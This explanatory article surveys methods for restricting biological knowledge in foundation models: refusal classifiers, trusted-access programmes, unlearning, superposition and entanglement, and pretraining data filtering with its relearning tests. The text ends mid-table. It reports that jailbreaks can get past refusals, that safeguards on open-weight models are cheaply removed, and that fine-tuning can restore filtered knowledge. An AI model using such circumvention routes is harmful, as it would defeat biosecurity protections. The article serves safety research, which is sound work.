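# Removing or restricting dangerous capabilities, such as biological knowledge, inside foundation models

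## What it means to gate a capability inside a model

A foundation model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large AI model that a developer trains once on a very broad collection of text and then puts to many uses. That text contains a good deal of biology, some of which would help both a vaccine researcher and a person planning an attack.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* uses the case of two groups of users to explain why data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training text, can be expensive. One group is a biosecurity laboratory that the developer has vetted. It works on dangerous viruses in order to defend against them, and it needs a model that can discuss advanced virology. The other is the general public, who should get help with a blood test, a symptom or a biology course, and with everything the model can do in other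 fields, but not with advanced virology. A model trained without virology text has one fixed set of capabilities, so the developer would have to train a separate model for each group. Anthropic, which develops Claude, considers this prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

Gating means making a capability available in some uses of a model and unavailable in others. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of test prompts built around this division by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk. A model should refuse some of the prompts when they come from the general public but answer them for verified researchers. It should answer another 144 prompts for everyone, because they cover harmless biology, though some are close to the boundary. SecureBio tested 52 models from 10 developers. On the prompts that call for refusal,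 the models' refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points, although some of the models date back to 2022.

Some help should go to neither group. OpenAI reserves its GPT-Rosalind series of biology models for approved organisations. According to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), it trains even these models to refuse requests that would meaningfully enable biological weaponisation.

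### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part lets each token's list take in information from earlier tokens, so that the model can, for example, connect a pronoun with the noun it stands for. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) part then processes each token's list separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

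A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what all these parts do. A small research model has tens of millions of them, while a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, has far more.

Pretraining sets the parameters. The model reads an enormous amount of text and tries to predict each next token, and a quantity called the loss measures how badly it does:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

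Here θ stands for the parameters, T for the number of tokens and p for the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 1.39 for a probability of 1/4, and zero for a probability of 1.

For each parameter, the gradient measures how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size, and repeats this over all the text. The rule doesn't reserve any parameters for virology. Training on a sentence about viruses can change parameters in every layer, including ones that sentences about cooking or contract law also change.

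Fine-tuning is further training, by the same rule, of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and decline certain requests. Outsiders can also fine-tune a model if they have its weights. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers and users only send requests, while an open-weight model's weights can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone.

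### What has to go and what has to stay

A capability is something a model can do when a user elicits its best performance. The model may do less on an ordinary request, since it can refuse a question it could have answered. A capability profile is the set of capabilities that one configuration of a model is meant to have. The opening case has two profiles, which differ only in virology.

Virology is hard to restrict because it is dual use, meaning the same knowledge serves good and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind reviews suspicious activity on the company's models, made a similar point in The Irish Times' *Artificial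 intelligence*, contrasting antidotes and vaccines with bioweapons.

To isolate a dangerous capability, researchers first sort text into two sets. Forget data comes from the target domain, which is the knowledge they want to remove or restrict, and retain data covers knowledge the model should keep. A virology paper would be forget data and a cookbook would be retain data, while an immunology textbook could reasonably be either. Some methods then try to collect the target knowledge in a module, a designated group of parameters that the developer can switch off or delete without retraining. Switching off or deleting parameters, usually by setting them to zero, is called ablation.

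Any method must remove the target capability, preserve the model's other capabilities, and ensure that later training does not restore what was removed.

Researchers often test whether a capability has been removed by measuring the model's loss on forget data it has not seen before. A natural baseline is a second model that never trained on the target domain. If the two models predict virology text equally badly, the removal worked about as well as never training on that domain. Many studies also use WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber hazards, on which guessing scores 25%. It is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge closely related to the dangerous material and do not measure whether someone could do harm with the model's help.

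The second demand is measured the same way, using the retain data instead of the forget data. Wrecking the model would easily meet the first demand but fail the second. Meeting both is difficult because of entanglement, which means that a dangerous capability shares data, parameters or reasoning steps with useful ones. If virology and immunology rely on the same parameters, removing knowledge of one also damages knowledge of the other.

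Researchers use a relearning test to check whether a method removed knowledge or only hid it. They fine-tune the model on some data from the target domain and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. If the model recovers it much faster than a model that never learned the domain can acquire it, the method had mostly hidden the knowledge. A low WMDP score by itself can't show this, because a model scores at chance whether it has lost the answers or merely fails to produce them.

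A method could meet all three criteria and still be useless to the laboratory if it permanently deletes the model's knowledge of virology for everyone. Anthropic therefore aims to preserve access for trusted users, as well as to restrict the capability precisely and maintain performance on other tasks. This explains the interest in modules that a developer could leave on for some users and off for others.

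### Controls outside the weights

Companies today mostly gate capabilities from outside the weights. They train models to refuse certain requests and run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They also vet customers and give approved ones a less restricted service. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have such trusted-access programmes.

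Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning and changes the model's parameters, so it fits the label "outside" only loosely. It still belongs with the outside controls because it changes how the model responds to a question about virology without removing what the model knows about the subject. Anthropic acknowledges that refusals and classifiers guard against dangerous outputs without altering the stored knowledge, and that a determined attacker may still find a jailbreak, an input that gets past them.

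In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. Whenever the classifier fired, the system passed the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The company had found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and the alternative to a crude block was to delay the release by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports benign requests that triggered the safeguards and sessions that stopped in the middle of a task.

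On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower block. After consulting internal and external experts, it had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from safeguarded content, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework now mostly reach Fable 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The classifier had become better at telling benign from dual-use requests, but because it treats all users alike, it cannot give vetted laboratories wider access. Anthropic relies on a separate vetting process for that, and in *Claude Mythos 5.2* it directs life scientists who want advanced capabilities to apply through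 its Life Sciences Verification Program.

OpenAI's arrangement comes closer to the opening case. On October 30, 2026, the company released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, with no added training data or fine-tuning. The two differ in what they will answer and who may use them. The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, was a separate model that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further on life-sciences data.

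The access rules are strict:

- Each organisation has to show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use case, sound governance and control over who uses the model.
- Non-government applicants also go through business verification and compliance checks.
- Government bodies have a separate route, for approved work in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.
- Customers must limit access to authorised users, and a qualified person has to review the model's output before it informs experiments, publications or weighty decisions.

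OpenAI's own test results, reported by Infobae, clearly show the difference between capability and behaviour. On a set of biorisk questions that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. When OpenAI took each model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%. The two models have the same weights, so a difference in stored knowledge cannot explain the 15-point gap. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how much capability a model's safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability, the level below "Critical" in its risk framework.

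Controls outside the model leave legitimate users the full capability, which no method that deletes knowledge from a single shared model can do. Developers can also adjust these controls quickly and vary them by user. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the refusal boundary more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic could correct an over-broad block on Fable 5 by retraining a system much smaller than the model. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US think tank, argues for managed access over blanket prohibition and points to the frameworks that already govern access to human genome data.

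Outside controls can also compensate for one another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of OpenAI's next flagship model, with the same underlying weights but different safeguards. With the classifiers disabled, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. Every variant with full production safeguards refused them all. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, and before the public release on November 17, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. The capability was still present in the model throughout, and one of the other variants, which OpenAI has not released, had no biological safeguards at all.

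A few techniques fall between restrictions outside the model and restrictions inside it. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic announcement from June about limits on using Claude to develop competing models. The announcement lists several methods, including steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity while it runs, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adds or changes a small number of weights. Both act on the model's computation, but neither removes knowledge.

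### When the weights are public

The previous section assumes that the developer runs the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer vet users, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers. Refusals remain in the weights, but they offer little protection. Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models and found capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She described removing the safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors.

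That finding is about access to information, which Guerra says is only one small step towards an attack. An attacker would still need to get materials, then build, test and release an agent. Developers also don't routinely test how their open-weight models hold up under this kind of pressure. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to such models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

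*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on open-weight models and biorisk, points out that safeguards for public weights have to be embedded in the weights themselves, because a bad actor can discard any software wrapped around them. The same actor can also keep training the model, which is why the field relies so heavily on the relearning test. Guerra wants safeguards that resist such tampering, but thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever build them.

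## Why dangerous knowledge has no separate place in a trained network

Ordinary training doesn't put a model's virology in a separate set of parameters that developers could find and set to zero. Removing it this way would otherwise be the obvious safeguard for public weights, because their safeguards have to be in the weights themselves. Entanglement can prevent this at three levels: the data, the parameters and the capability.

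Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that vaccine knowledge overlaps with weapons knowledge. A single paper can contain both, and a developer who sorts text by document has to put the whole paper in either the forget data or the retain data.

Ordinary training lets every text update every weight, so several sources may have influenced any given weight, as Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan point out in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). Even if a developer had sorted every document perfectly, the trained network would contain no record of which document changed which weights.

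A model can perform a harmful task by combining harmless knowledge with general reasoning. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) give a very small example in *Gradient Routing*. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it, on only five of the ten handwritten digits. It could also rebuild the other five with low error, presumably because the digits share strokes and curves. A language model might likewise combine cell biology, statistics and a careful reading of published methods to answer a virology question that its training data did not answer.

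In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks, each on two unrelated groups of tasks involving strings of zeros and ones, and then tried to keep one group and remove the other. They ranked the neurons by how much the wanted tasks depended on them and deleted the least important first. Performance on the wanted tasks soon fell, though a short period of retraining could restore it. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the wanted tasks recoverable, they could often recover some of the unwanted tasks too. The result depended heavily on the random seed used for training, and in some networks deleting neurons separated the two groups well.

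### Features that overlap

One explanation for this mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text mentions a dog. A model keeps a list of numbers for each token, which can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers treat a feature as a direction in that space. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, so if the model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

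*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks place features along almost perpendicular directions, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference is tolerable if most features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which stores two features in a single number. One feature adds 1 and the other subtracts 1, so a later step can read a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, that happens in one input in 10,000.

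Overlap causes more trouble when someone wants to delete a feature. Let u and v be two feature directions of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3 between them. To delete the first feature, a developer removes everything that lies along u. This changes v as well:

v′ = v − (u·v)u = v − 0.3u

|v′|² = 1 − 0.3² = 0.91

Deleting u also removed 9% of v's squared length, although v was not the target. If u represented a fact about a virus and v a fact about the immune system, the deletion would have weakened the model's knowledge of the immune system fact too.

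Most overlaps are probably much smaller than this, but they add up. According to Shi and colleagues, if d feature directions of length 1 share a space of m dimensions, and d is larger than m, their squared overlaps must total at least d(d − m)/m. Take 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions:

10,000 × (10,000 − 1,000) / 1,000 = 90,000

That total covers about 100 million ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is about 0.0009, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.03. Deleting one direction would remove an average of only 0.09% of another feature's squared length. Deleting 100 such directions, perhaps to remove a modest part of virology, would remove about 9% of each remaining feature's squared length.

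These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a complete list of a large model's features. Researchers estimate features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A 2024 project, covered in the survey by Shi and colleagues, built dictionaries of up to 33.5 million entries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers expected the full number of features to be orders of magnitude larger still. The harm from a 9% loss is also uncertain, because it depends on how later layers use the feature.

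There is some evidence that overlap between features matters in trained language models. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause bad behaviour elsewhere. According to the survey, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suggest this happens because strengthening one feature also strengthens the features that overlap with it. They fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on a mixture of secure and insecure examples. Leaving out the half of the data closest to toxic features reduced misaligned outputs from 87 to 57. This supports their explanation, but filtering the data with a language model as the judge worked about as well.

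*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental overlap from structural overlap, which reflects a real connection in the data. A larger model might have less incidental overlap because it has more room. It would not necessarily have less overlap between virology and immunology if the two fields describe the same molecules and processes.

### Other parts take over

A developer could also search for virology knowledge by ablating parts of the model one at a time and checking what the model can no longer do, but other parts may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with the output it had produced on other prompts. They then measured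 how much each remaining layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer.

When the researchers ablated layer 18 in one example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so practice with missing parts could not explain the effect.

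Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested smaller ablations on ordinary text by removing single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Across model families and sizes, they found that the rest of the model partly made up for the missing head, an effect called self-repair. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

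Self-repair is weaker evidence of a second stored copy than it appears. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to normalisation, a step that rescales the model's internal numbers before it makes a prediction. Removing an attention head usually makes those numbers smaller overall, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Both studies also removed attention components, while Ghosal and colleagues cite earlier findings that models store factual knowledge mainly in their MLP layers. The experiments do show that a developer can't judge a part's importance just by removing it, because the model may still produce the answer even if that part normally supplies it.

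More recent but ambiguous evidence also suggests that a model may spread one piece of information over many places. Shi and colleagues report a 2025 study of GPT-2 small in which a single two-way distinction about position in a sentence was spread across at least ten entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. However, the same study showed that a sparse autoencoder can split up a feature because doing so suits its training objective, so the ten entries may reflect the autoencoder more than GPT-2 itself.

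### Facts and skills

Facts are the easier target, since a developer can list them and write a question for each. Ghosal and colleagues did this with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each article had its own selection of extra neurons, which the researchers could switch off, alongside neurons shared by every article. They compared the results with those of a model retrained without the target articles, and found that the facts fell into three groups:

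- Shared facts appeared in several articles, and the model still knew them after the researchers switched off one article's neurons.
- Unique facts appeared in one article, and the model mostly lost them.
- Inferred facts also appeared in only one article, but the retrained model could still predict them without it.

The model could infer the fact from related knowledge even though the only article that stated the fact was gone. This shows that the capability is entangled with that related knowledge.

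A skill is harder to delimit. To troubleshoot a failed laboratory experiment, for example, a model has to understand the procedure, think of possible causes and suggest a check that would tell them apart. It can learn much of this from chemistry courses, equipment manuals and ordinary reasoning about cause and effect, all of which developers want to keep. Developers also can't write a complete list of test questions, because experiments can fail in endless ways.

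Some advanced skills depend on simpler ones, as Michaud and colleagues showed with another artificial task. A network had to determine whether a string had an odd or even number of ones in certain positions. Four simple versions used four positions each, and a combined version used all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on all five versions, 27 learned the combined one within 2 billion examples, but none of the 40 trained on the combined version alone did. The researchers' explanation is that a network first computes the simple answers and then combines them. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses the same idea in its theory, in which a model acquires a higher skill only after it has all the prerequisites.

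If troubleshooting works in a similar way, removing the simpler skills would damage everything else that relies on them, while removing only the final step would leave most of the skill in place and let someone rebuild the rest with further training. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that real tasks may not show such a strong effect. Many specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need broad training on text.

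### Why some domains may still separate

Specialised facts are rarer than general skills, and fewer other abilities depend on them. Losing an obscure detail about one virus would not harm most of what a model does. The unique facts in the Wikipedia experiment fit this view. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this is because an article's own neurons receive far fewer conflicting updates from other text than the neurons shared by all articles, and so learn its unique facts first.

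Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole domains. They compared models trained on all their data with models trained without specialised fields, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those trained without a field fell further behind on that field but stayed close on the material they were trained on. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to the field. If so, specialised knowledge may become easier to separate as models grow, though the trend is based on a single training run per method at the two largest sizes.

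Superposition complicates this argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that important or frequent features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones share directions. Sharing does little harm in normal use. If two unrelated features each appear in one input in 1,000, they appear together in only one in a million, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) treats the resulting interference as negligible for sufficiently rare features. But in the example with a cosine of 0.3, deleting the first feature's direction removes 9% of the second feature's squared length every time the second appears, even if the first is absent.

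Entanglement may also depend on how a model is trained. Michaud and colleagues trained one of their small networks further on the wanted tasks, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero. They could then delete more neurons, and a little retraining did not restore the network's ability to do the unwanted tasks.

A developer could test whether virology is separable by training two otherwise identical models, one on all the data and one without the virology text. Roland and colleagues compare such models using the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that the full-data model needed to match the other model's loss. In one of their experiments, with 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on such stories. It predicted them as well as the full-data model had after 65% of its training,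 so it had learned much of what it needed from other stories.

For virology, the developer would measure the ratio on virology text and on a neighbouring field such as immunology:

| Ratio on virology | Ratio on immunology | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Close to 1 | The domain separates well |
| Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Other text already teaches the capability |
| Low | Low | Both fields depend on the same text |

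These comparisons measure entanglement in the data and the capability. To measure it in the parameters, the developer would remove virology knowledge from the full-data model after training, then compare that model with the one trained without virology data. If the two are equally poor at virology but the edited model is worse at immunology, the extra damage comes from shared parameters.

Apart from their general data, Roland and colleagues tested virology alongside cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, none of which is close to it. Their results are therefore little evidence about whether virology can be separated from a closer field such as immunology. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a target capability overlaps heavily with a desired one. They also caution that loss may not fully measure what a model can do. To test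 a skill such as troubleshooting, a developer would need to give both models failed experiments to diagnose as well as text to predict.

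## Filtering the knowledge out of the pretraining data

Data filtering is the standard for judging every other method, because deleting virology from a trained model can at best match never having trained on it. The edited model must perform like one trained on filtered data, both on ordinary tests of virology knowledge and on relearning tests, which measure how quickly further training restores that knowledge.

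A filtered model has usually seen a little of the text it was meant not to see, because filters miss some documents, and it can infer some facts from the data that remains. A method could therefore match a filtered model and still leave some dangerous knowledge in place.

### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a complete filter for a language model. The researchers came from EleutherAI, an AI research group, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. They released a first version of *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and instructional text. The filter worked in five steps:

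1. **Keyword screen.** A language model extracted specialised terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A program then searched every training document and flagged those containing at least two of the terms.
2. **Classifier.** A much smaller language model read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the target knowledge. The researchers had trained it partly on papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that it would recognise the material outside scientific journals.
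3. **Removal.** The researchers deleted every document that scored above a threshold. They set the threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping hazardous text.
4. **Replacement.** In the last phase of training, they filled the gaps with documents that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Without this step, the filtered model would have read less science overall.
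5. **Training.** They trained a new model from scratch on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, repeating a little of the data to make up the difference.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The keyword search takes very little computation, and the classifier runs only on the small share of documents that the search flags.

### What filtering removed in two 2025 studies

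O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed everything the keyword screen flagged, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same for the web text but used the classifier on the data for the last phase of training.

The researchers measured the results with the biology questions in WMDP, after changing the benchmark to make guessing from the options harder. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a completion version, which doesn't show the model the options together and instead tests which answer it assigns the highest probability.

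Later in August 2025, Anthropic published its own study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The last column of the table shows how much of the unfiltered model's lead over chance disappeared with filtering.

| Study and filter | Model size | Documents removed | WMDP score, unfiltered to filtered | Lead over chance removed |
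|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong, multiple choice | 6.9 billion | 8.42% of web text, 9.36% in last phase | 43.0% to 35.4% | 42% |
| Same model, completion | 6.9 billion | As above | 36.3% to 24.4% | All |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak, multiple choice | 6.9 billion | 8.42% of web text, 4.96% in last phase | 43.0% to 34.0% | 50% |
| Same model, completion | 6.9 billion | As above | 36.3% to 26.8% | 84% |
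| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | "Medium" | Not reported | 33.7% to 30.8% | 33% |

The strongly filtered model scored no better than chance on the completion version. It still scored above chance when the answer options were included, which may reflect test-taking shortcuts as well as leftover knowledge.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. Over four general benchmarks, the weakly filtered model averaged 57.9% and the unfiltered model 56.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

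O'Brien and colleagues also saw no clear drop in performance on school and college biology. They reasonably left virology and medical genetics out of that test because both overlap with WMDP, but this means they didn't measure the loss in the fields closest to the target domain, where entanglement should be worst. Anthropic's researchers did see losses in nearby fields when they made their filter too aggressive, mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology.

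The Anthropic result is smaller and harder to interpret. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the 33% reduction amounts to 2.9 points. At the chosen threshold, the researchers found no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities, which included science, code and prose. They did not test relearning but recommended doing so in future work.

Chen and colleagues also compared six classification methods on synthetic documents, which a language model wrote in answer to harmful and harmless questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful with the share of harmful documents that get flagged. Claude was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. They also tried having Claude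 check what the small model flagged, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A classifier's test score is therefore a weak guide to how a filter will affect the model. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could relearn the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on text related to WMDP, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best available methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' WMDP scores, but it quickly undid the protections added after training.

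*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports a similar gap in models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. One filter removed biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Models trained on the filtered data needed 85 million and 92 million tokens of biology text, respectively, to reach the unfiltered model's loss on biology. A model that was trained first and then treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method, needed 13 million.

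Filtering resists fine-tuning much better than the alternatives do, but the amounts of fine-tuning involved are small. The longest test used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the model's original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in rented computing. Training the model originally took about 15,600 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip).

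The estimate assumes that someone already has suitable text, which may be the harder part. WMDP reports that its datasets and tests, which cover only proxy knowledge, cost over $200,000. The choice of text also mattered in the relearning tests, where scientific papers from the WMDP collection restored more knowledge than the same amount of text that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining good data may become an attacker's main bottleneck, but they acknowledge that how the effort put into a dataset affects the result is poorly understood.

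The researchers also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by adding false biology documents to the last phase of training. This brought no convincing improvement and sometimes raised the WMDP score. Filtering also seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous knowledge. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. The researchers suggest that the difference arises because a model can be abusive without any precise information, while scientific facts come from a small share of the documents.

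A filter also can't stop a model from using knowledge that a user supplies in the prompt.

### The labelling problem

A filter can only remove what it recognises. Shilov and colleagues write that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* had 44% precision at 98% recall and led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that get flagged. Taken at face value, these figures would mean the following for 100 million documents:

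Removed: 8% × 100,000,000 = 8,000,000

Hazardous and removed: 44% × 8,000,000 = 3,520,000

Harmless and removed: 8,000,000 − 3,520,000 = 4,480,000

Hazardous in total: 3,520,000 / 0.98 ≈ 3,592,000

Hazardous and kept: 3,592,000 − 3,520,000 ≈ 72,000

The developer would lose about 4.5 million harmless documents and still train on about 72,000 hazardous ones.

However, the original paper gives the 44% and 98% as scores for the keyword screen, before the classifier runs. They also come from a test set in which about 36% of the documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web. A better guide is a sample of about 75,000 web documents flagged by the keyword screen, of which a large language model labelled only about 11% as hazardous. At that rate, about 7.1 million of the 8 million removed documents would be harmless. The keyword list helps explain this, since it includes terms such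 as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

The number of hazardous documents left behind is less certain. If recall were 98%, the 11% figure would imply that about 19,000 remained. But the researchers measured recall mainly on scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The keyword screen had already flagged every web document in the test set, so those documents can't show how much hazardous web text the screen missed.

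Adding the classifier to the keyword screen reduces the waste. In the last phase of training, it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%, while the WMDP scores in the table changed little. But it can't catch dangerous documents the keyword screen missed, because it only checks the ones the screen flagged.

Documents that the filter misses can greatly weaken its effect. Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When even a small part of the Spanish text got past the filter, the model became much better at Spanish. Gradient routing, which confines target knowledge to chosen parameters during training, is less affected by missing labels.

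Outsiders can't do this calculation for commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the developers that have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none of them gave precise details of what and how much they removed or how they checked the results.

### Protein models

Developers of specialised biological models also rely on filtering. A protein language model represents a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. During training, it learns to predict hidden letters from the rest. Researchers can use the model to estimate how a mutation would affect a protein, which is useful for developing medicines but could also help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

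Developers have excluded viral data from several such models. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the exclusion made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins.

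It was less clear whether these exclusions would last. Scale AI, working with Princeton University and other partners, reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it. Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its makers had excluded from its training data, and some of its dual-use capabilities improved. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost capability had returned.

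Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and several other institutions, addressed this in October 2026 by training 23 protein models, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The models used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, and came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full dataset had about 50 million protein sequences. The narrowest filter removed sequences from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the dataset. Wider filters removed sequences from viruses that infect any eukaryote (0.26%) or from all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8%.

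The table shows results for the widest filter. The second column gives the increase in loss on viral proteins compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. The third gives the compute needed to fine-tune the filtered model back to the unfiltered model's loss, measured on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses.

| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins | Cost of recovery |
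|---|---|---|
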